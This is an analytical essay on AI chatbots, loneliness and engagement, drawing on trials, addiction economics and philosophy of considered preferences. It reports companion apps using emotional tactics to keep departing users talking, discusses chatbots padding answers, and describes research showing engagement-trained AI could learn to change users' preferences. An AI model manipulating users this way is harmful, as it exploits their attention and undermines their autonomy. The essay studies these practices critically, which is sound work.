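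People who have few others to talk to might gain more. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, told UBC News that AI companions could be valuable for isolated people such as the elderly, whereas students have plenty of chances to meet others. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That result is encouraging, but people often join such programs when they are loneliest, and some would have felt less lonely even without the chatbot.

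### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Asking people to start using a chatbot reveals little about those who have used one for years. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao gave this as a reason for asking regular users to stop instead. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They offered about half of them $80 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest $5.71 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent from other devices. Of the two-week participants who finished the study, 81 percent kept to the break.

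Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who took a two-week break than among those who took a one-day break. People on the longer break also met others in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). They worked about as many hours as before. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. In written answers, about 8 percent described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as a recipe from a relative.

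Participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent). Still, the result is consistent with the French trial, in which adding personal conversations made people lonelier. In this trial, removing mostly practical conversations made people less lonely, although the two trials had different participants and very different uses of AI.

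Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Allcott and other researchers, published in 2020 and 2026, as evidence that people who deactivate their social media accounts can end up socializing more offline and feeling better. Giving up ChatGPT also increased offline socializing, but it had no detectable effect on mood or general well-being. People who quit ChatGPT also lose a tool that helps them with their work, which could cancel out some of the benefit. Or the benefit may have been too small to detect, since a trial of this size could easily have missed a gain of 0.09 standard deviations, like the one from the phone payments.

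### Assigned use and chosen use

The French trial measured the effect of chatbot use that participants had not chosen. Rational addiction is a theory about chosen use, so the trial's results are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that people use chatbots because it makes them better off.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a month of daily personal conversations with a chatbot makes 20 people out of 100 better off by 5 points each and the other 80 worse off by 2 points each. If everyone knows which group they are in, only the 20 talk to a chatbot. Researchers then ask all 100 to do it. The 20 would have done so anyway, so nothing changes for them, but the other 80 each lose 2 points. Compared with a control group left to its own habits, the average effect is −(80 × 2)/100 = −1.6 points, so the trial would show harm even though every voluntary user benefits.

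The ChatGPT break is a better test of Becker and Murphy's theory because it took away something people had chosen. But feeling less lonely without it does not prove that they had chosen badly, since a person may accept slightly less company in exchange for finishing their work sooner. Two weeks after the break, participants also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives (0.18 standard deviations each), which is harder to explain as the result of such a trade-off. However, Zhao and colleagues included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which left out those who valued it most or would have found it hardest to stop.

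It seems more likely that people misjudge this harm. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe probably isn't thinking about loneliness, and the effect is too small for them to notice in their own life. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations means that a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53 percent of the time.

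The benefit is much easier to notice than the harm. De Freitas and colleagues asked people beforehand how lonely and disconnected they would feel after 15 minutes with a chatbot. On average, they expected a score of 43.6 but reported 34.5 afterward. People therefore learn from experience that chatbots are better company than they had thought, but they may learn nothing about a harm that builds up over weeks.

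Some of this learning shows up in whom people want to talk to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 981 people in Fang's trial, who said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Preference for humans fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent among those who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters. Neither changed much among those who kept to impersonal topics.

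Shi and colleagues use the term "path dependence" for the way one good experience with an AI makes a person more likely to choose an AI again. This closely resembles adjacent complementarity, and a rational user could learn in the same way. But a rational user needs to know all the downsides of use, and a pleasant conversation reveals only the immediate ones. Orphanides and Zervos's model, in which people start with mistaken beliefs and learn by using, fits this better than Becker and Murphy's original. People in Orphanides and Zervos's model eventually learn of the harm, but chatbot users might not, because the harm is so small.

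Incentive sensitization does not explain the French results either. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, "wanting" grows out of proportion to pleasure. The French participants enjoyed their conversations and had them because researchers had asked them to, so how often they talked does not measure "wanting". The theory also does not explain why a pleasant conversation would lead to more dinners alone.

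One question in the trial bears on the pull of AI. It asked how many euros people would need to stop using AI for a week. Fréget and colleagues wrote in their plan that this sum might rise even if well-being did not. That result would look like a gap between what people will pay for and what does them good. But the questionnaire's wording covers all use of AI, including for work, even though the registration describes the question as being about personal use. Someone who had discovered during the month that a chatbot was good at planning budgets would also ask for more money. And because the question was hypothetical, people had little reason to think hard about the figure.

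### Why heavy users do worse

People who choose to use chatbots heavily tend to be worse off. In Fang's trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, whatever the format or topic. The French research center CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23 percent of people under 40 in France had used an AI as a source of psychological support, a friend or a lover, and linked such relationships to distress and loneliness.

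These patterns could appear either because chatbots made people lonely or because lonely people turned to chatbots. According to MIT Media Lab's *openai study finds links between chatgpt use and loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, because the researchers had not assigned people different amounts of use.

Studies that follow people over time help a little in separating cause from effect. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Both results are consistent with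 chatbot use and loneliness reinforcing each other, but also with a third cause. For example, someone whose friendship is slowly ending might first turn to a chatbot and later become lonelier.

The ChatGPT break partly tests whether more minutes with an AI cause more loneliness. If they do, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no such relationship. People who had had an account for longer gained more, however many minutes a day they spent on it. So at least for practical use, the loneliness of heavy users may largely reflect who they are. How long an assistant has been part of someone's routine seems to matter more, perhaps because people gradually stop asking each other for help.

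### People who say they are addicted

None of these trials set out to recruit people who felt unable to stop using chatbots. In 334 entries from 14 Reddit forums, such people often attributed their dependence to being able to get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. Some had become absorbed in role-play and others in a relationship with a companion chatbot. A third group kept asking one question after another, so a chatbot can be hard to stop using even without a personality. Different strategies for cutting down seemed to help different groups.

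Accounts like these help us learn what the problem feels like and which kinds of use to study. They can't show how common it is, because people who enjoy a chatbot for ten minutes and then go to bed have little reason to write about it. They also can't show that the writers are addicted in either theory's sense. As Anderson and Wood found with Instagram, people who think of their use as an addiction feel less in control of it.

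A larger collection has some of the same problems. For *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues gathered 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and inferred signs of addiction from the text, without diagnosing anyone. About 62 percent of the posts came from the Replika app's forum, which has under 3 percent of the communities' combined members. The researchers took only popular posts from the Character.AI forum, and those may well be more dramatic than the rest.

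Surprisingly, they found that disruption to daily life came up more often with companions that acted as coaches or guardians than with those that acted as romantic partners. Coaching may itself be more disruptive, perhaps because people hand over more of their decisions. But someone whose life is already in disarray is also more likely to look for a coach.

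## What maximizing engagement does to each kind of user

The chatbot trials compared people who used a chatbot with people who used it less or not at all. A developer usually compares two versions of a product and keeps the one people use more. The effect of that choice on users depends on how they decide to start and end a session.

### Users who plan every minute

The farsighted chatbot user in the earlier example settled at 50 minutes a day, with a daily utility of 750. Each unit of habit stock cost that user 30 a day, and reinforcement had a strength of 0.2. For someone who cares about every future day as much as today, the same equations give a settled routine of

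minutes = (60 − cost) / (1 − 2 × reinforcement)

Suppose the developer tests two changes. Version A lowers the lasting cost to 24, perhaps by not sending messages late at night. Version B raises the lasting cost to 36 and reinforcement to 0.3, perhaps by having the companion tell stories that continue the next evening and keep the user up. Use settles at 60 minutes with either version (36/0.6 with A, 24/0.4 with B), but daily utility rises to 1,080 with A and falls to 720 with B.

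The company's usage figures would eventually look the same for both. A user who could choose would prefer A to the original and the original to B. But in an A/B test the company assigns the versions, so people's minutes show only how much use was best for them given the version they got. Even if every ChatGPT user were a rational addict, version HH's higher return rate would therefore be weaker evidence of benefit than it seems.

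This user's foresight limits how much the company can exploit them, because they would never start using a product they expected to leave them worse off over their lifetime. The limit is looser once they have the habit. With a habit stock of 50, quitting reduces utility by 1,500 on the first day, 750 on the second and so on, for a total of 3,000. If the company made the app so bad that each of the next 100 days had a utility of −20, staying would give a total utility of −2,000, and quitting at once would still be worse. Users who foresaw this would not have joined, so the company can exploit them this way only through changes they did not expect.

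### Users who look ahead only when they join

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models a person who thinks ahead when deciding whether to join a platform but not when deciding how long to stay. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but once the person has joined, they value each extra minute on it more. The platform earns money from attention, so its most profitable design is the most addictive one that people will still join.

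In the example that Ichihashi and Kim use for their graphs, someone who spends an amount of time a on a platform with addictiveness d gets a net benefit of

1 − e^−(a − d) − 0.5a

The last term is the value of whatever else the person could have done. Addictiveness, d, is the extra time the person needs to get the same enjoyment. If a is in hours and d is zero, the person stays for about 42 minutes and gets a net benefit of 0.153. Each minute of added addictiveness makes them stay one minute longer. A platform without competitors therefore raises d to 0.307, or about 18 minutes. The person then stays for an hour and gets a net benefit of zero.

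Being able to refuse therefore protects this person from a loss, but the platform can still take away everything they would have gained. If the person has only half an hour to spare, the platform has no reason to do this, because they would spend all of that time on it anyway. Ichihashi and Kim note that their model does not fit people who join a platform and then use it cautiously.

### Cold plans and hot moments

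In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) developed their 2002 model of hot and cold states. They treat use in the hot state as a mistake of attention. In their example, the smell of a barbecue turns a person's thoughts to food, which is usually a helpful shortcut. With addiction, the same kind of shortcut can keep the person from considering anything except using the drug.

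The model has a ladder of addictive states. A person who uses moves up one step, and a person who abstains moves down one. In the cold state, the person can decide to use, or can plan to abstain and then choose how much to expose themselves to cues. Staying at home is safer than going to a party, and a clinic is safer still but costs more. The appendix by Bernheim and Rangel gives the value of planning to abstain on step s without going to a clinic:

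u + p × b + δ × [(1 − p) × V(s − 1) + p × V(s + 1)]

Here u is the immediate value of the chosen activity, b is the immediate benefit of using, δ is the discount factor, and V is the value of the person's future from each step onward. With probability p, a cue puts the person in the hot state, and they use even if they had planned not to.

Someone who plans to abstain every day moves by 2p − 1 steps a day on average. If p is 0.45, they move down one step every ten days. If a better-timed notification raises p to 0.55, they move up one step every ten days, even though their preferences and plans haven't changed. Since p tends to be higher further up the ladder, the climb can speed up. The change from moving down to moving up resembles crossing the threshold in Becker and Murphy's model, but here a person can cross it without ever deciding to use.

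Stronger cues also change what people decide in the cold state. Bernheim and Rangel's proofs imply that a higher p can make people near the bottom of the ladder more careful and people near the top more likely to give up resisting. Those at the top have less to gain from moving down because it is now harder to stay on the lower steps. A developer who strengthens an app's cues may therefore lose some cautious newcomers and get more use from people already in trouble.

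### One more item

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply a similar division to a single session. Their platform aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. An impulsive part of the mind, system 1, reacts to each item, and a deliberate part, system 2, decides whether to leave when system 1 is not interested. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the user's own.

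Each item is worth v on average to system 2 for as long as the user is interested, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the user is still interested. The expected number of items up to the point when interest ends is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

and each is worth v − W after subtracting the value of the time. The user would now like to leave. But with probability p the last item appealed to system 1, and the user goes on to the next without thinking. The same can happen after that item, so the expected number of unwanted items is

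p + p² + … = p/(1 − p)

Each of these is worth nothing and costs W. Adding the two phases gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected utility is negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and does not open the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after foods like potato chips that are hard to stop eating.

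The table applies these equations to an invented platform with W = 1.

| Version | v | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Longest session from moreishness alone | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The second and third versions both lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14. One leaves the user with 20% of the original benefit and the other with 140%, but a company that measures only average session length can't tell them apart. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, sessions lengthen to 15 items and the user gets no benefit from them. Every test up to that point looks like a success, but a slight further increase makes the user quit "cold turkey".

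The padded version does not depend on impulsive behavior. Its items are less valuable but take longer to satisfy the user, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over six messages would have the same effect, even on a user who thinks carefully about each message.

Moreishness can be good for users, because what appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p, so that v rises with moreishness. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, utility increases from 5 to 6 and sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11. Utility then falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 18.6 items. If a developer made a companion a little warmer and saw both use and satisfaction rise, they could take this as a reason to keep going and make the product much worse.

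Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly foresee how long they will stay, but the phone users who tested time limits foresaw only about three-quarters of their temptation. If users of the platform foresaw three-quarters of their unwanted items, they would keep coming back until each session contained about 6.7 of them, and each session would then leave them worse off by 1.7. They might notice such a loss after enough sessions.

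This model has no habit stock, so past use does not change p, q or v. It therefore describes overuse within a session and, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, is not a model of addiction. Bernheim and Rangel's ladder model adds an effect of past use, since each lapse makes the next one more likely.

### What the company could check

Surveys can help a company tell which kind of change it has made, but they are easy to misread. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether longer sessions leave users more satisfied. In the moreish version above, users get an average utility of about −0.3 from sessions of 9 items and about 8.5 from sessions of 40, because users who stay that long have usually stayed interested. The company could conclude that long sessions are good for people, even though the change that lengthened the average session removed most of the session's value. A better test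 would be to assign people to different versions at random and compare their satisfaction.

Adding breaks is another test. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder to take a break, which has no value itself but gives system 2 a chance to leave and doesn't reduce interest. These reminders raise utility from 1 to 1.3 in the moreish version, but reduce it from 5 to 3.9 in the original version, where nobody stays by impulse. So if many users leave at a reminder, as some may when ChatGPT suggests a break, that suggests they already wanted to stop.

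Return visits are more informative than session length in this model, because system 2 decides whether to open the platform. This supports OpenAI's decision to give more weight to whether people come back than to how long they stay. Return visits lose this advantage if people open the app automatically or because of a notification. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos that friends share through other services, which can draw people into a session they didn't choose to start.

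### Ratings after one conversation

Chatbot developers also use ratings, which contain information that usage data does not. A user who sat through six messages to get a simple answer can give the conversation a thumbs-down. If people judged the whole session and counted what else they could have done with the time, their ratings would come close to measuring utility in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

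A rating given after one conversation still leaves out what happens later. A developer who selected replies by such ratings would favor those that are pleasant now and harmful later, just as the one-day trial in the earlier example favored ignoring the habit. Advice that upsets a user that evening but saves a friendship would get a low rating. The ratings also miss changes in taste. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models lost most of their extra appeal within a month.

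Ratings and usage therefore have different weaknesses, and using both is better than using either alone, but both tend to favor immediate appeal.

### Answering a goodbye

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user at some point would like to leave, which a feed can't easily detect. People in a conversation sometimes say that they're leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a goodbye in 11.5 to 23 percent of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

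They then tested how six companion apps respond to a user's goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. On five apps, 37 percent of the 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would be hurt. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used such a tactic.

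These figures don't explain why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues point to the companies' financial motives, and the contrast with Flourish fits that explanation. But the companions may also have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction, and on several of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters with their own personalities. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these replies were selected because they kept people talking.

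To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. The exchange ended in one of the same six replies, except that the neutral one was plainer.

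| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to be left alone | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

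Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but in 75 percent of 250 conversations that continued after a tactic, the person said again that they were leaving. About 43 percent of people answered politely, and some reassured the companion, while 15 percent reacted with annoyance or discomfort ("Are you threatening me?").

The neutral reply closed the conversation, while all the others invited an answer, which may explain some of the difference. An ordinary question such as "Will you be back tomorrow?" might also have kept people for a while. The most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than the neutral one, which matters little once but could add up for someone who says goodbye every night.

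A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint that there was one more thing to say. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, but people expected to enjoy continuing no more than those who got a neutral farewell (about 57 in both groups). It thus increased the pull of the conversation without increasing the expected pleasure, as incentive sensitization predicts for a cue. However, people had met the companion only 5 or 15 minutes earlier, and the hint worked equally well after either interval. Nobody becomes sensitized that quickly, so a cue can produce this pattern through curiosity alone.

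### Whether losing users restrains developers

A company that wastes its users' time should eventually lose them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users' ability to leave keeps their utility from falling below zero, and when users differ, it can keep some users' utility above zero. Suppose that 50 of 100 users have better things to do, with W = 1.2 instead of 1, while v is 1.5 and q is 0.9 for everyone. The busier users leave once there are more than 2.5 unwanted items per session. With 2.5 unwanted items, the 100 users view 1,250 items in total. With 5, the 50 who remain view only 750. A company that maximizes total use rather than use per session would therefore stop at 2.5, and the less busy users would keep half of their original benefit.

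But if only 10 of the 100 are busy, pushing further raises the total from 1,250 to 1,350. Losing users is then worth it to the company, and the users with the fewest alternatives get the worst product. For an AI companion, these are likely to be people with few friends. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps combine very long sessions with high rates of quitting over time. We would expect this pattern from a moreish product, though people also quit apps because the novelty has worn off.

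Competition between platforms can leave users better or worse off. In Ichihashi and Kim's example, a person with an hour to spare gets a net benefit of zero from a single platform and about 0.07 from two rivals, because either rival would lose the person if it offered too little. With only half an hour to spare, the person gets 0.143 from a single platform and 0.112 from two, because the total time is then fixed and each rival makes itself more addictive to take minutes from the other. If people could join only one platform, neither rival would be addictive at all. Few people are limited to one, since someone devoted to an AI companion can still scroll through a feed.

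One app's addictiveness may benefit users of competing apps. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes an app that switches to extremely addictive content, which lengthens sessions but discourages people from starting new ones. In that model, a competitor such as Instagram might respond by showing fewer ads.

People might also try to protect themselves by limiting their own use. Ichihashi and Kim find that a limit on everyone's time can make platforms less addictive. In the example with one platform, a cap of 42 minutes would restore the person's full benefit. But one person's limit doesn't affect how the company designs the product, so nobody in the model sets one. Real people do set limits, because limits help with self-control, but the same reasoning suggests that a few people's limits give a developer little reason to change the product.

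### Subscriptions and reputation

Charging a flat fee changes the incentive more directly. Ichihashi and Kim show that platforms that earn nothing from attention make their services as good as possible to join and profit by raising the price. A chatbot company with flat fees even has a reason to prefer short conversations, since each reply uses computing power. But users do not necessarily gain. A platform without competitors can charge users as much as the service is worth to them, and under some conditions people are better off with free, somewhat addictive platforms than with good ones that charge.

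Real companies rarely depend on flat fees alone. When De Freitas and colleagues tested the companion apps, three of the six carried advertisements and all but Flourish sold premium extras. Monthly subscribers can also cancel, and a company may reasonably suppose that daily users are the least likely to do so. That would give it a reason to promote daily use even though it earns nothing extra from each conversation.

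Companies could also agree to limit addictive features. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, such an agreement raises every company's profit if addictive features are expensive enough to develop, because the companies stop spending money to compete for the same minutes of users' time. The agreement would need enforcement, because each company would still gain by secretly breaking it.

The risk to their reputation discourages companies from using tactics that people recognize as manipulative. After the first goodbye experiment, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the companion "clingy" and "possessive". In the study of the fictional app, pleading, pressure and restraint all made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Participants stated these intentions after reading a single message, so their answers may not predict what attached users would do.

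The hint that there was one more thing to say was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but it had no detectable effect on their intention to quit or criticize the app. A company that tested all six replies and tracked both session length and cancellations would probably choose the hint.

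## Whether such systems serve or exploit considered preferences

A companion app may keep someone talking by hinting that it has one more thing to say. The person may later be glad they stayed, or may wish they had gone to bed. To decide whether the app served or exploited them, we need to know what it means to want something on reflection, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

### What makes a preference considered

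The economist John Harsanyi thought a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose Nadia thought every evening about the sleep she was losing and how much calmer she felt after talking to her companion. If she still wanted an hour with it, Brandt would count that desire as rational.

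In Robinson and Berridge's theory, "wanting" can persist whatever a person believes, so a sensitized person's urge might persist however many facts they learned. The urge could therefore pass Brandt's test even if the person hated having it. Harsanyi's condition about the state of mind would probably exclude the urge, but then someone has to decide which states of mind are good.

Another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, focused on what people think of their own desires. In 1971 he described two drug addicts who both crave the drug, one who wishes the craving did not move him to act and one who is happy that it does. On this view, the strength of a craving does not show whether a person endorses acting on it. Frankfurt's account fits the way many people talk about their phones, but a person can disapprove of a desire for poor reasons. Some of the young adults who felt ashamed of their AI partners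 may have absorbed other people's contempt.

Economists often rely on choices people make in advance. Allcott and colleagues use such choices to distinguish an app's addictive features from its engaging ones. Both kinds increase use, but an engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time on the app in future, while an addictive feature is one they use in the moment but would rather not have when choosing in advance. Advance choices are easier to observe than hypothetical desires, but people make good ones only if they know the product, and newcomers to AI companions don't.

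These accounts often agree. They all imply that someone who knows the facts, dislikes the urge and pays for a lock has a considered preference for using the app less. When the accounts disagree, it is harder to say that a company is exploiting someone.

### Exploitation and harm

Exploitation here means gaining from a gap between what a person does and what they would endorse. Philosophers usually define it more broadly, as taking unfair advantage of someone, which also includes paying starvation wages.

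A company can exploit people without making them worse off overall. In the earlier example, the user who ignored the habit talked to the chatbot for 75 minutes a day, when 50 would have been best. If the company earns a cent a minute from advertisements, 25 of its 75 cents come from minutes the user would not endorse. But the user is still better off than they would be without the chatbot.

People can also be harmed without being exploited. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping to stop, but the host gains nothing from the mistake, unlike a bar that puts out free salty chips to sell more drinks.

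A company does not need to intend any of this. If it releases whichever version wins an A/B test, it can profit from a gap that no employee has noticed. Ignorance makes the company less blameworthy, but that excuse is weaker once employees object, as the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did to version HH.

### Heavy use under each model

The assumptions of Becker and Murphy's model imply that rational addicts do what they would endorse, so a company cannot exploit them unless it misleads or surprises them. Fitting the model to someone's behavior therefore can't establish that a company isn't exploiting that person.

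Misinformed users are the clearest exception. In Orphanides and Zervos's version of the model, some people start a harmful habit because they underestimate their own risk. A company that knows about the risk and hides it profits from their mistake. Children are another exception, because the model assumes stable preferences. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have well-formed preferences about how much social media is good for them. Their experiment included only adults, so it can't show how children's use compares with the amount they would endorse.

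Even well-informed adults can be stuck with a product that they would all prefer not to exist. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and others in which people reported benefiting from social media when they considered it in isolation, but the overall effect turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. For example, an app might be worth −2 to each student in a school if everyone uses it, because it takes up their evenings, while being the only one left out is worth −10. Every student would join, although all of them would be better off without the app. AI companions create less pressure of this kind, since a companion is just as useful if none of the user's friends have one. But if enough people spent their evenings with companions, there would be fewer people to go out with.

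In models with a self-control problem, only part of a person's use fails to serve their considered preferences. Allcott and colleagues put that part at 31 percent for the phone apps they studied. To see why a product can be overused and still be worth having, consider the chatbot again. Talking for c minutes every day had a utility of 30c − 0.3c², which is highest at 50 minutes and falls to zero at 100. Anyone who talks for between 50 and 100 minutes is overusing a product that they are better off having. In general, someone who uses this chatbot k times as much as would be best for them keeps this share of the attainable benefit:

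1 − (k − 1)²

If 31 percent of use is excessive, then k, the ratio of actual to ideal use, is 1/0.69, or about 1.45, and the person keeps about 80 percent of the benefit. At twice the ideal amount they keep none, and beyond that they would do better to quit. The 80 percent figure depends on the invented curve, and the benefit would disappear sooner if the harm from extra minutes grew more steeply.

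If a user is sensitized, the strength of their urge to use a system does not show whether they would endorse using it. A grandmother who feels a strong urge to check for photos of her grandchild, and is glad that she checks, is not being exploited.

The users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o are a harder case. Arguing publicly for keeping a model takes more thought than responding to a notification, so the protests are better evidence of endorsement than chat logs would be. But months of conversation with a flattering model may have influenced what those users endorse.

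### Whether a rational self exists to consult

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that inconsistent choices conceal a true preference. Many economists treat such choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists take the inner agent's rationality for granted without explaining its psychology.

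One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake.

Another example is more relevant to AI companions because it concerns choices made in advance. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Similarly, Nadia might allow herself 20 minutes an evening if she sets next week's limit after lunch, but 90 if she sets it on a lonely night, so a company that wanted a loose limit could ask her at night.

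The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who has defended a form of preference purification, replied that purification needs no inner agent. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge, we can infer from her own attitudes that she would rather not binge. (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized.) His reply works for people whose attitudes mostly favor the same choice, but it does not help with the mug, because the students probably had no other attitudes that favored one price.

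Some mistakes can be identified without reconstructing a person's considered preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy identical energy on a more expensive tariff are making a mistake, because everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing. Similarly, a chatbot that pads its answers takes more of the user's time to give the same information.

For other cases, Bernheim and Rangel have proposed relying only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. Only one of Nadia's two limits allows an hour, but three hours exceeds both. Her considered preference may therefore be a range, and a company that keeps her talking for three hours pushes her outside it. This approach works well for the heaviest users but is less useful for someone who goes ten minutes over a limit.

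Sugden would drop the search for hidden preferences. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, explains that Sugden wants to base economics on contractarianism, which asks what people could agree to, each from their own point of view. Nadia and someone who never wants a limit could probably both agree that strict locks should be available and that subscriptions should be easy to cancel, even if neither could say what Nadia truly prefers.

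### Why the plan should count for more than the moment

Kleinberg and colleagues count the deliberate self's preferences as the user's own. That choice needs a defense, because the user's desire to keep scrolling at midnight is as real as their earlier plan to stop at ten.

The example of present bias gives a good reason to side with the user's plan. In that example, a user planned to skip an evening conversation with an AI companion but had it anyway. Suppose that was on Tuesday. Even that evening, they would rather skip Wednesday's conversation, and on Wednesday morning they wish they had skipped Tuesday's, because only the harm is left. The user therefore opposes each evening's conversation on every day except the day it takes place. This reason depends only on what the same person thinks on different days, so it doesn't require an inner rational agent.

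People can also be wrong when they plan ahead. At noon, Nadia may underestimate how bad the loneliness will feel at eleven that night, which makes a strict evening easy to plan. Her plan deserves more weight if she has had many such evenings and still agrees with it the next morning. In the phone experiment, most people who could set limits kept restrictive ones to the end, which suggests that the limits were more than a passing resolution.

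### When the AI changes the preferences

All of these tests rely on what the user thinks, but an AI that talks to someone every day can change what they think. When training an AI, developers usually assume a fixed reward function, which scores each action by how good its result is. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the scores depend on the user's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can alter.

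In their main example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after n exposures is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This is positive from the third exposure onward. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time has the same incentive, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The system could learn to change Bob even if no developer intended it. The example shows that the incentive exists, but not that any particular feed has acted on it.

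One remedy is to have a different version of the user do the scoring, but Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts and found problems with all of them.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards turning users into people who are easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it rewards such changes even more |
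| The user's at the start | Can lock in views that the user would have outgrown |
| The user's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping users improve beyond that |
| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The user's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One version that someone picks as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change the user |
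| Every version the user could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging an AI by considered preferences means treating one version of a person's preferences as correct, so this approach has the problem in the seventh row. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that helped him become a poet would turn him into someone who rejected that ambition.

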